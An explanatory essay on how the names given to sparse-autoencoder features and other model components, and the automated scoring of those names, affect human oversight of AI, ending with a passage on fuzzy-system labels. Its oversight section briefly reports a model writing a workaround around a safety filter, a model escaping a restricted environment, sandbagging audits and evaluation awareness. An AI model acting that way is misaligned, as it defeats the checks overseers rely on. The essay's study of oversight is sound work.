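# How the names given to a model's internal components affect human oversight

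## What inside a model gets a name, and who relies on it?

A large language model is the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and predicts the next piece of text. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody decides in advance what each number will stand for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training. They pick out a part of the model (a component), study when it is active, and attach a word or short phrase to it (a label), such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "code error".

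Other people then read the labels, including overseers, who use information about a model to decide whether it is safe, faulty or fit for release. Overseers seldom have time to study a component directly, so the wording of its label may itself influence their decisions. For example, "secrecy" and "discretion" could both accurately describe the same component but sound like different findings.

### Neurons, features and dictionaries

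When a model processes text, each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a fragment of one). The list may have thousands of entries. The simplest component to name would be a neuron, which is a single entry in the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an ideal neuron whose value is large whenever the text contains the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. When researchers change that value by hand, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things. The label "blue" would be justified for this neuron, but many real neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person.

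The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than a layer has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

If concepts do share neurons, researchers have to name a particular combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations. They call this a feature, but they define the term differently. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to have some causal effect on how the model expresses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word for a purely geometric object whose meaning still has to be shown. A workable compromise is to call any unit or direction a feature if researchers treat it as representing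 one pattern or concept, whether or not they are right.

Researchers widely use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the dictionary holds three features, each a fixed mix of the two: "French" is (1, 0), "recipes" is (0.6, 0.8) and "contracts" is (−0.6, 0.8). The neurons' activations are (3, 4) on a word from an English recipe and (−3, 4) on a word from an English contract. The second neuron's activation is 4 both times, so neither "recipes" nor "contracts" would suit it as a name. The autoencoder rewrites the first pair of activations as 5 × "recipes" and the second as 5 × "contracts", so a different feature is active for each word.

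But the reading (3, 4) also equals 6 × "French" plus 5 × "contracts". The autoencoder uses "recipes" because that takes one feature instead of two. "Sparse" refers to this preference for few features, which is an assumption about how the model works rather than something observed in the activations.

Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on one layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations. Up to 35% of the variation was therefore not captured by any feature that could be labelled.

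This process produces a numbered list of features without labels. Another language model usually labels each feature later by reading the texts on which it is active. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which people have no words. A labeller who meets such a concept must either coin a term or borrow the nearest familiar one.

### Why people read the label and not the data

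Even a modest dictionary has too many features for a person to inspect them all. In a common setup, a dictionary has four to eight times as many features as the layer has neurons, so a layer of 4,096 neurons yields between about 16,000 and 33,000. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 12 million features that were active at least once in a large sample of text. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need a century to look at each of them once. The paper describes its dictionaries as holding "too many features to inspect exhaustively", and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives the same reason for using language models to write the descriptions.

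People therefore search through the features, and Templeton and colleagues found that labels made searching much more effective. A label gave a sense of each feature at a glance and worked as "a kind of helpful 'variable name'". A programmer chooses a variable's name, and the program runs identically whatever the name is. The name affects only the human reader, whom it can mislead as well as help, which is why the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned decades ago against hopeful names for parts of programs.

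Researchers are the first to depend on labels. Neuronpedia (2026), a public database of model internals, lets them search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by running a text through a model or by matching their search terms against the written explanations. Searching the explanations for "lying" returns whatever an earlier labeller described in similar terms. Researchers can then read a feature's full record, including the texts that activate it most strongly, but they have already used the labels to choose which records to open. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

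Auditors already have a suspicion in mind when they read labels. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The team did not use SAEs, but a separate analysis found a feature for refusal that was especially active on the tests, and the paper acknowledges that the team might have taken it as evidence of deliberate underperformance.

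Developers use labels when they write system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic chose SAE features to match a list of concepts that included deception and distress, then flagged training transcripts where one of those features was unusually active. An automated step discarded groups of transcripts where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups by hand.

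Policy analysts, regulators and journalists mostly get the finished report and can't run the model to observe a feature themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists features for concealment and strategic manipulation alongside things the model did, such as escaping from a restricted environment. A labelled activation is a different kind of evidence from an action, but readers who find both in one paragraph have to distinguish them without help.

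In more recent reporting, readers depend on a score as well as a label. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines each audit transcript with interpretability tools, a judge rates the readouts from 1 to 10, and the public sees the share of transcripts rated 6 or higher. That share was 43% for "evaluation awareness", which roughly means that the model treats a situation as a test and acts on that. cheema, an outside reader, complained that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure left it unclear how common the awareness was.

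### Granularity, valence and familiarity

Labels for the same component can differ in several ways, and three of them seem the likeliest to matter to an overseer.

Granularity is how broad or narrow a label is, and how many labels cover the same concept. It depends partly on the labeller and partly on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The same presumably holds for worrying concepts, so an overseer might find a single entry for dishonesty in a small dictionary and a dozen narrower ones in a larger dictionary, such as white lies, forged documents and bluffing at cards.

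Valence is how good or bad a label sounds, apart from what it describes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* names one feature "secrecy or discreetness", which combines a suspicious-sounding word with an approving one. Both words fit the texts that activate the feature, which include talk of black-ops missions and a remark about someone donating to a synagogue under a pseudonym.

Familiarity is the extent to which readers already use the word in a label and have expectations about it. A serial number is not familiar in this sense. Mental terms (words normally used of minds, such as "deception", "goal" or "fear") are very familiar, and they lead readers to picture somebody who deceives or is afraid. Templeton and colleagues warned readers that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature labelled "deception" could reflect any of the three.

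### Wrong labels and swaying labels

A label may be wrong. If somebody labels the feature for contracts "recipes", a colleague can catch the error by reading the texts that activate it. A common check is to give a judge only the label and ask which texts will activate the feature. The label's detection score measures how well the judge does. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score supports a claim about when the feature is active, but not about what the feature does to the model's output.

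A label can score perfectly on detection and still bias overseers through its wording. A judge might pick out exactly the same texts whether a feature is labeled "secrecy" or "discretion". If overseers who see "secrecy" hold a model back more often than those who see "discretion", the difference comes from the wording, since the evidence is the same. Different reactions to two labels can also be justified. "Deception" implies that somebody conveys something false and "secrecy" does not, so an overseer should react differently to them when each is accurate. Bias is the part of the reaction that goes beyond what the evidence supports, so measuring it requires two labels that fit the same feature equally well.

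In one episode in the Mythos Preview report, an accurate label still needed a caveat. After a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model wrote a workaround that left the user to add the setting later. A cluster of secrecy-related features was active as it did so, although the text never mentioned concealment. Anthropic interpreted these features as tracking the circumvention of a check, not as evidence that the model considered circumvention wrong. Someone who saw only the word "secrecy" could easily have concluded that the model thought it was doing something wrong.

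### One invented feature under four names

An invented example illustrates the differences. Entry 20417 in a dictionary is a feature that fires (becomes active) when a speaker withholds information. Of the twenty texts that activate it most strongly, twelve come from novels and film scripts. The other eight include a press officer declining to comment, a doctor putting off a diagnosis and a friend hiding plans for a surprise party. In five of the twenty, the speaker also lies. An auditor sees the feature fire in a customer-service model. A customer has asked for a discount code, the company has instructed the model not to give codes out, and the model replies that it cannot share them.

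If the screen shows only "feature 20417", the auditor must open the record and read the activating texts to find out what the feature responds to. This is the most reliable method but also the slowest. With several hundred other numbered features active on the same reply, the auditor may well never get to this one.

If a component is named "secrecy", an auditor naturally asks what the model withheld, from whom, and on whose instructions. The auditor then finds the company's instruction and can decide whether it was proper.

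An auditor who sees the name "deception" looks for a false statement. The reply contains none, so the auditor probably searches other transcripts and may send the developer a note before finding anything. There is also a risk that the auditor takes the lack of a lie as a sign of a well-hidden one.

If the feature is named "characters keeping secrets in fiction", the auditor checks whether the customer had asked for a story. If the customer had made an ordinary service request, the auditor is likely to dismiss the activation as noise. Discarding fiction is sensible when the feature really is about fiction, as in Anthropic's filtering step, but here the auditor would miss a real case of a model withholding information from a customer.

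"Deception" fits five of the twenty texts and is too strong, while the fiction label fits twelve and is too weak. "Secrecy" fits all twenty, but so would "discretion". An auditor who investigates the reply when it is labeled "secrecy" but approves it when it is labeled "discretion" is responding only to the wording.

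## How are labels made, and how often do they fit?

A language model usually writes a feature's label, and another model tests it. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023 for single neurons, and others have since adapted it to the features that sparse autoencoders find. An overseer who reads a label therefore relies on one model's summary of the texts that activate part of another model, and on whatever test that summary has passed.

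### From activating texts to a phrase

The open-source pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* is typical. It first runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and records where each feature is active. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, about 30% were active no more than 200 times in the sample, and half of those were never active, so a labeller has few or no examples to work from.

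For each feature that turns up often enough, the pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens each. It puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature is active and lists the strength of each activation after the passage. It then gives the passages to a large language model (the explainer) and asks it to describe what they have in common and to "produce a concise final description". One feature was active on passages such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position".

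The explainer gets no information about the network except these marks on pieces of text, so its task is roughly like guessing the rule behind a highlighted document. Explaining a million features costs around $200.

### Scoring the phrase

A judge model then uses the label, without the original passages, to predict the feature's activity on other text. This test has three common forms.

In simulation, the oldest of them, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what uninformed guessing would achieve. In detection, the judge reads whole, unmarked passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. Detection and fuzzing cost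 at most a fifth as much as simulation. The two also catch different mistakes. A label that names the right words but the wrong kind of context can do well in fuzzing and worse in detection.

Here is an invented detection test for entry 20417. The judge gets twenty new passages, and the feature is active in ten of them. With the label "secrecy", the judge correctly says yes to eight of the ten active passages and correctly says no to nine of the ten inactive ones. The average of the two rates is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85, and guessing would give 0.5. Some researchers report a close relative of this average, on which guessing also gives 0.5. Other labels might do as follows:

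| Label | Active passages recognised | Inactive passages ruled out | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "secrecy" | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.85 |
| "discretion" | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.85 |
| "characters keeping secrets in fiction" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.75 |
| "conversation" | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.70 |

The fiction label loses points on the active passages because it is too narrow, and "conversation" loses points on the inactive ones because it is too broad. An overseer who sees only the final score can't tell which kind of error lowered it.

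Even with a score of 0.85, a label can fit many passages on which its feature is inactive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* reports that a typical feature is active on fewer than 0.01% of passages, or fewer than 100 in a million. A judge who wrongly matches "secrecy" to one in ten inactive passages would match it to about 100,000 inactive passages per million. An auditor therefore has fair grounds to expect some secrecy in the text when the feature fires, but learns almost nothing about whether there is any when it doesn't.

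The automatic scores correlate moderately with human ratings. In the same paper, people rated how well 81 labels described about 700 passages, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Where the wording gets in

Several routine decisions in this process affect which words end up on an overseer's screen.

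How specific a label is depends partly on which passages the explainer is given. Given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, it tends to write short, specific labels that don't fit passages that activate the feature more weakly. Passages from the full range of activation strengths produce labels that cover more but can be too broad to mean much. For entry 20417, an explainer given only the top five texts might well have produced the fiction label. A dashboard that shows only the label doesn't show how the passages were chosen.

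The request for brevity also affects the choice of label. A full description of entry 20417 would be something like "a speaker withholds information, more often than not in fiction, and sometimes also lies". Anyone who has to shorten that to one or two words must choose between terms with very different overtones. None of the scores above depends on label length. The pipeline's developers think shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to include length in the scoring, which would add to the pressure to be brief.

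Explainer models also have verbal habits. The filtering instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a project on generating such labels, tell a judge model to be wary of vague ones such as "things", "terms" and "descriptions", and of broad comma-separated lists. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, observe that explainers have different linguistic biases and often contradict each other about the same feature. The usual tests would not correct a habit of writing "secrecy" instead of "discretion", because the two score alike.

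Finally, a label can describe either what triggers a feature or what the feature does to the model's output. Almost all automated labels describe triggers, because the explainer works from text that the model has read. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* describes a feature that, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6. For such cases, the paper proposes an intervention score, which is calculated by steering the feature, letting the model write some text, and measuring how much easier it becomes for a judge to guess the label from that text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that are hard to label by their triggers may be easier to label by their effects.

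A label such as "deception" could describe a feature that is active when the model reads about deceit, or one that makes the model more likely to write deceitful text.

### Labels that fit and labels that fail

Many automated labels are good. In tests of the pipeline above, labels by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were similar to labels written by a person. Developers have also been fairly modest about them. In 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote that automated labels were only hypotheses about what a feature represents.

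Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked some feature labels by hand. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, public dictionaries for each of its 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. For each feature, they asked whether it was active on texts that matched its label and whether steering it changed the output accordingly.

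Some features passed both tests. The feature labelled "Mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and most strongly on the words most closely related to coffee. When the researchers turned it up, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. Turning up a feature for regret, mourning and sadness changed a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one.

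Other labels failed in ways that their wording gave no hint of:

- "References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was just as active on the exposure setting of a camera.
- A feature in a late layer with the label "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers turned it down, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead. Two features in other layers had exactly the same label and behaved differently again.
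- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active after the words "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but was inactive on the word "coffee" alone.
- "References to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" was the label of a feature that was active on almost 94% of all tokens. An auditor who saw it light up in a transcript would have learned nothing about accountability.

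Steering also had unexpected effects for features whose labels looked straightforward. Turning up a tennis feature slightly changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only when the feature was turned up further. Turning up a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. Labels that describe what activates a feature don't describe its effects, so these cases are stronger evidence against using the label to control the model than against the label itself.

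Ronge and colleagues picked their examples and did not try to estimate how common such failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern for using the method where safety is at stake. That seems a good reason not to trust any one label without checking it, but it doesn't establish what proportion of labels an overseer should distrust. Some of the failures also look easy to repair. For example, "words containing 'coff'" would have been an accurate label.

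Kim and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often labels fit. They built a visual tool for checking labels and applied it to 16,384 features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each feature had labels from three explainers, and each label had three scores. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features into categories, and a classifier extended each researcher's decisions to the remaining features. By this method, between 45% and 51% of the features counted as well explained. Another 43% to 46% were active on texts with no coherent pattern, so no label would have suited them. Only a small remainder had a clear pattern that the explainers had missed.

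These percentages are rough. Each researcher assigned final categories by hand to only about 100 features or fewer, and the classifier agreed with a set of reference judgments much less than the researchers did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The reference judgments came from one of the paper's authors with help from a language model, so they are not ground truth either.

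A rule that relied only on the automatic measures wrongly classified 58% of the incoherent features as well explained. Human experts correctly identified between 67% and 87% of the incoherent features, depending on the session. If this holds more generally, a respectable score next to a label is not a good reason to skip reading the texts that activate the feature.

One of the study's three researchers read the explainers' phrases before the activating texts. For one feature the phrase was "missing", so the researcher looked for things going missing, found few, and rejected the explanation. The researcher reversed the decision after noticing that the texts contained paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two more features. The other two researchers read the texts first and had no such trouble. The example covers only three features and one person, but it shows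 how an adequate label can mislead a specialist who takes its wording too literally.

### When the feature stays inactive

Someone who reads the label "harmful requests" will probably assume that the feature is active on harmful requests in general. The explainer looked only at requests on which the feature was active, so the label is not evidence for this assumption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested it in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it.

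To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. They left out the feature's label because early trials with labels produced passages less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise. The sensitivity score is the fraction of new passages that activate the feature.

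They applied this to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features in their sample whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (under 2%) were active on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, people rated passages without knowing which were real. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real ones, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it, so the imitations were good.

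For most features with high-scoring labels, then, the assumption roughly holds. But Tian and colleagues dropped about four fifths of the features they sampled because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened passages, and they warn that dropping them may favour simple features. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger.

One cause of low sensitivity is that another feature responds to part of the concept instead. *DECODE* describes a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked well explained on its own, but a reader of the first feature's label would not have guessed the exception.

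A change of language can have the same effect. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and native speakers checked the paraphrases. The Serbian appeared in both Latin and Cyrillic, because software can convert one alphabet to the other without changing a word. Karne then selected features of Google's Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels on Neuronpedia described content, such as "political leaders" or "diseases and conditions". If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on every other version of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it was not, for an early and a late layer.

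| Version of the sentence | Missed in layer 16 | Missed in layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In the late layer, a feature was more than four times as likely to miss a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic as in reworded English. The two Serbian versions have identical words, so the nine-point difference between them can't come from meaning. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that the model saw most often in training, and the order of the rows fits that explanation.

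The absolute gap is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Karne chose features that were already active on English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage, and he describes the Serbian figures as upper bounds for this reason. He also checked each feature only at the last token of a sentence, so it may have been active earlier. A related feature may also have been active instead, in which case the model represented the content under another dictionary entry.

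Labels from two different explainers gave nearly the same results, and a manual check found the labels largely accurate for the texts that activated their features most strongly. Better labels of the same kind would therefore not have helped. The labels needed to include where they were less reliable, as in "political leaders, least reliable in Serbian Cyrillic". An auditor who used a "deception" feature to screen transcripts in a less common language would need that information, but the usual label would not include it.

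### What a good score leaves open

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on an assumption made in the studies so far, that a high score at least means the label has captured something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of research models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The copies had learned nothing, yet in many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for their features got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained models. The test did not give everything a high score, since a control in which each word had a new random representation every time it occurred scored close to chance.

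This is probably because a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one particular word. A label such as "the word 'return'" then predicts the feature almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained model responded to a wider variety. The labels for the random networks may be perfectly accurate, but they describe the text rather than anything a network has learned. Similarly, a feature that responds only to the word "deception" and one that responds to deceit in many forms could both have high-scoring labels containing that word.

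A feature's effects may be a better guide here. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, intervention scores did distinguish a trained autoencoder's features from a random one's. This is a different comparison, because the underlying language model was trained in both cases.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked whether a judge could get a high score without using the label. He looked at fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In active passages, the software that built these tests marked only the tokens with fairly strong activations. In inactive passages, it marked as many tokens as were active at any strength in the average active passage. Inactive passages therefore had more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active ones. A rule that counted marks and ignored every word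 scored 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. The rule had to know in advance how many marks the inactive passages had, but a version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features.

This shows that a high score on these tests is not in itself evidence for the label. However, the judges mostly seem not to have used the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answers, the score of the one original judge he could still run barely changed. He also ran a simulation test on new passages without such clues, using a commercial decision model called Jev as the judge. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when he shuffled the labels among features. So the labels carry information about when features are active, although 0.331 is far below 1. Chen did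 not find that published rankings of dictionaries were wrong.

Scores also depend heavily on incidental choices. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how far each feature kept its position relative to the others. A value of 1 means that features keep their relative scores exactly, and values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection, the results were:

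| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| The explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Average scores hardly changed. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the scores of individual features varied a great deal, and the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Some of the variation between collections may be genuine, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but that doesn't explain the variation between random draws. An overseer should therefore put little weight on a single label's score, even if the average for the whole dictionary is sound.

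Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording a label barely changed its detection score, as should be the case if the score measures accuracy rather than persuasiveness. Fuzzing scores were much less stable under rewording, at 0.24 and 0.27. But fuzzing was unreliable whatever they changed, so this instability doesn't show sensitivity to tone.

### Human and machine names compared

So far a machine has done most of the judging, but in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge. They work at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models around a fixed library of named concepts instead of looking for features after training. A language model had named the library's 33,732 concepts, and the team worried that it might have given fluent names to groups of text that no person would recognise as a concept.

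For each of 100 concepts, researchers listed the words that were unusually common in the texts assigned to it. For instance, a word that makes up 1 in 100 words in those texts but 1 in 10,000 overall is a hundred times more common than expected and would rank high. Nine annotators, who saw only these lists, named each one and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept 55% of the time and rated 17% of the lists as incoherent or noisy, with the rest in between.

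In a second phase, eight annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where a name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. Each set of names included the machine's name, the names people had written, and two distractors, which were the names of similar concepts.

| Source of the name | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
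| Person | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar-sounding name | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The low ratings for distractors show that annotators were not accepting just any plausible phrase, which partly answers the team's worry. The machine's names beat the human ones in 62% of paired comparisons. This counts in favour of automated labelling, particularly because the people had written their names from the same word lists that the annotators used to judge the names, while the machine had worked from other descriptions of the texts.

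The study is small, and it covers groups of texts that the company later trained a model to represent. Features that an autoencoder finds in an ordinary model may be harder to name. The study also does not show why people preferred the machine's names, which may have been more accurate or may only have sounded more like names for concepts. Madsen and colleagues could test this by asking people to use each name to predict which new texts belong to the concept. If people rated the machine's names higher but did not predict better with them, the annotators would have been responding to the wording.

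## What did research on fuzzy systems find about words for learned parts?

Engineers were naming the parts of fuzzy systems decades before anyone labelled features in a language model. Fuzzy systems are programs made of rules such as "if the temperature is high, the colour is strong". In the first ones, people chose both the words and the numbers that defined them. Later, algorithms learned the numbers from data while the words stayed the same, so "high" could end up meaning something no reader would expect. Researchers in this field have therefore long studied whether a word still fits a part that a machine has adjusted.

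### How a fuzzy rule works

The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 to represent classes without sharp boundaries. An ordinary set either contains a temperature of 125 °C or doesn't, but a fuzzy set can contain it to any degree between 0 and 1. The set's membership function gives the degree for each value.

A linguistic variable connects such functions to words. Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, follow Zadeh in defining it by a name, a set of terms, a grammar that generates the terms, a range of possible values, and a mapping from each term to a fuzzy set. For example, a variable named "temperature" might have the terms "low", "medium" and "high" and cover values from 90 to 140 °C.

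*From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) gives an example from the textile industry. An expert wrote eight rules to predict the colour yield of dyed polyester from the dye concentration, the temperature and the time. Under one rule, the yield is very high if both the temperature and the concentration are high.

To apply this rule, the system needs membership functions, and the ones here are invented. Suppose that "high" for temperature rises in a straight line from 0 at 110 °C to 1 at 130 °C, and that "high" for concentration rises from 0 at 1% to 1 at 3%. For a batch at 125 °C with 2.2% dye:

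- the temperature is high to degree (125 − 110) / (130 − 110) = 0.75
- the concentration is high to degree (2.2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.6

A common way to compute "and" is to take the smaller number, so the rule applies with a strength of 0.6. Other rules apply to the same batch with their own strengths. The system combines all the rules' conclusions into one predicted yield, giving more weight to rules that apply more strongly.

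Like variable names in a computer program, the words do not affect this calculation. *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, by Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, points out that any fuzzy set can in principle be chosen for each term, as long as the same term always gets the same set.

### When the word stays and the function moves

Until about 1990, experts wrote most fuzzy systems by hand, and researchers assumed that people could understand them. In the 1990s, researchers turned to learning the systems from data, which made them more accurate but much harder to read. According to Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, serious efforts to combine accuracy with readability began in about 2000.

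Suppose an algorithm adjusts the dyeing system to fit 500 past batches, and the system predicts most accurately when the degree to which a temperature counts as "high" rises from 0 at 95 °C to 1 at 105 °C. A batch at 105 °C used to be high to degree 0 and is now high to degree 1. The wording of the rule hasn't changed, so a dyer who reads it will probably still think of something like 130 °C.

Hüllermeier calls the interpretability of learned fuzzy systems a myth. He argues that the algorithms tune fuzzy sets to make good predictions, not to match the meaning of a word. The sets also depend on a random sample of data, and a few outliers can shift them a lot. He doubts that every learned set can be described by a meaningful word, let alone one that different users would understand the same way. Somebody reading a learned rule has to guess what "high" means, because no expert chose the word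 with a meaning in mind. His arguments are conceptual, not experimental, and he accepts that small, handwritten systems can be easy to understand.

Fumanal-Idocin (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, writes that neural methods such as ANFIS, which tunes a fuzzy system much as a neural network is trained, still "have problems retaining linguistic interpretations".

Some drift is easy to detect. Bodenhofer and Bauer require that any relation between the words also hold between the functions. Readers expect "small", "medium" and "large" to come in that order, so the three functions must follow the same order along the axis. The paper shows a setting that breaks this rule by placing "medium" to the left of "small". The condition is weak, because three identical functions would satisfy it. A stronger version also requires that no function dips and rises again, and that the three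 functions add up to 1 at every value.

The dyeing system could pass even the stronger version if "low" and "medium" had moved down along with "high". Detecting this kind of shift requires comparing the new functions with the old ones. An index called GM3M combines measures of how far each function has moved, how much its width has changed, and how much its area still resembles the original. But the standard is still the designer's original functions, so a perfect score would not help a reader whose idea of "high" differed from the designer's to begin with.

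### Cointension

The function under a label needs to match the reader's own concept. Zadeh called this match cointension. Two concepts are cointensive if they refer to almost the same things, so a label is cointensive if its function and the reader's concept apply to similar cases.

Suppose a dyer would call 40 of last year's batches high-temperature. If the learned function gives a high degree to 38 of them and to hardly any others, the word and the function are cointensive. They are not cointensive if the function also gives a high degree to 200 batches that the dyer would call medium. The detection score for a feature's label measures something similar, with a judge model in place of the dyer.

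A reader's concept is hard to write down. Balazs and Koczy addressed this by interviewing users about what they meant by words such as "hot" and building fuzzy sets from the answers. This works when a system has a few words and a few known users, but it would be slow for anything larger, and the next user may mean something different by "hot".

### A test that uses only logic

In *A Logic-Based Approach for Evaluating Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers* (2009), Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli test labels without asking anyone what the labels mean. They assume only that readers expect ordinary logic to apply to the rules. Two logically equivalent sets of rules should therefore lead to the same decisions, whatever "high" and "short" mean to a reader.

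Their test treats each label only as a logical symbol and each rule as a row in a truth table. A standard algorithm simplifies the table, for instance by merging two rows that differ in one entry. The researchers then turn the simplified table back into fuzzy rules and compare their accuracy with that of the original rules. If accuracy barely changes, logic applies to the rules and a reader can reason with them, but if it changes a lot, the labels may not mean much.

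Here is a small invented example. A system sorts batches of fabric into dark and pale, and the rule that applies most strongly decides:

1. If the temperature is high and the time is short, the shade is dark.
2. If the temperature is high and the time is long, the shade is dark.
3. If the temperature is low, the shade is pale.

A reader would naturally take "long" to mean "not short". Rules 1 and 2 then reduce to "if the temperature is high, the shade is dark", because the time makes no difference. The table shows the results of using two different pairs of membership functions for time on a batch that is high-temperature to degree 0.7 and low-temperature to degree 0.3, and that spent 40 minutes in the dye.

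| Functions for time | "Short" and "long" at 40 minutes | Original rules | Merged rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.5 and 0.5 | dark 0.5, pale 0.3: dark | dark 0.7, pale 0.3: dark |
| With a gap between them | 0.1 and 0.1 | dark 0.1, pale 0.3: pale | dark 0.7, pale 0.3: dark |

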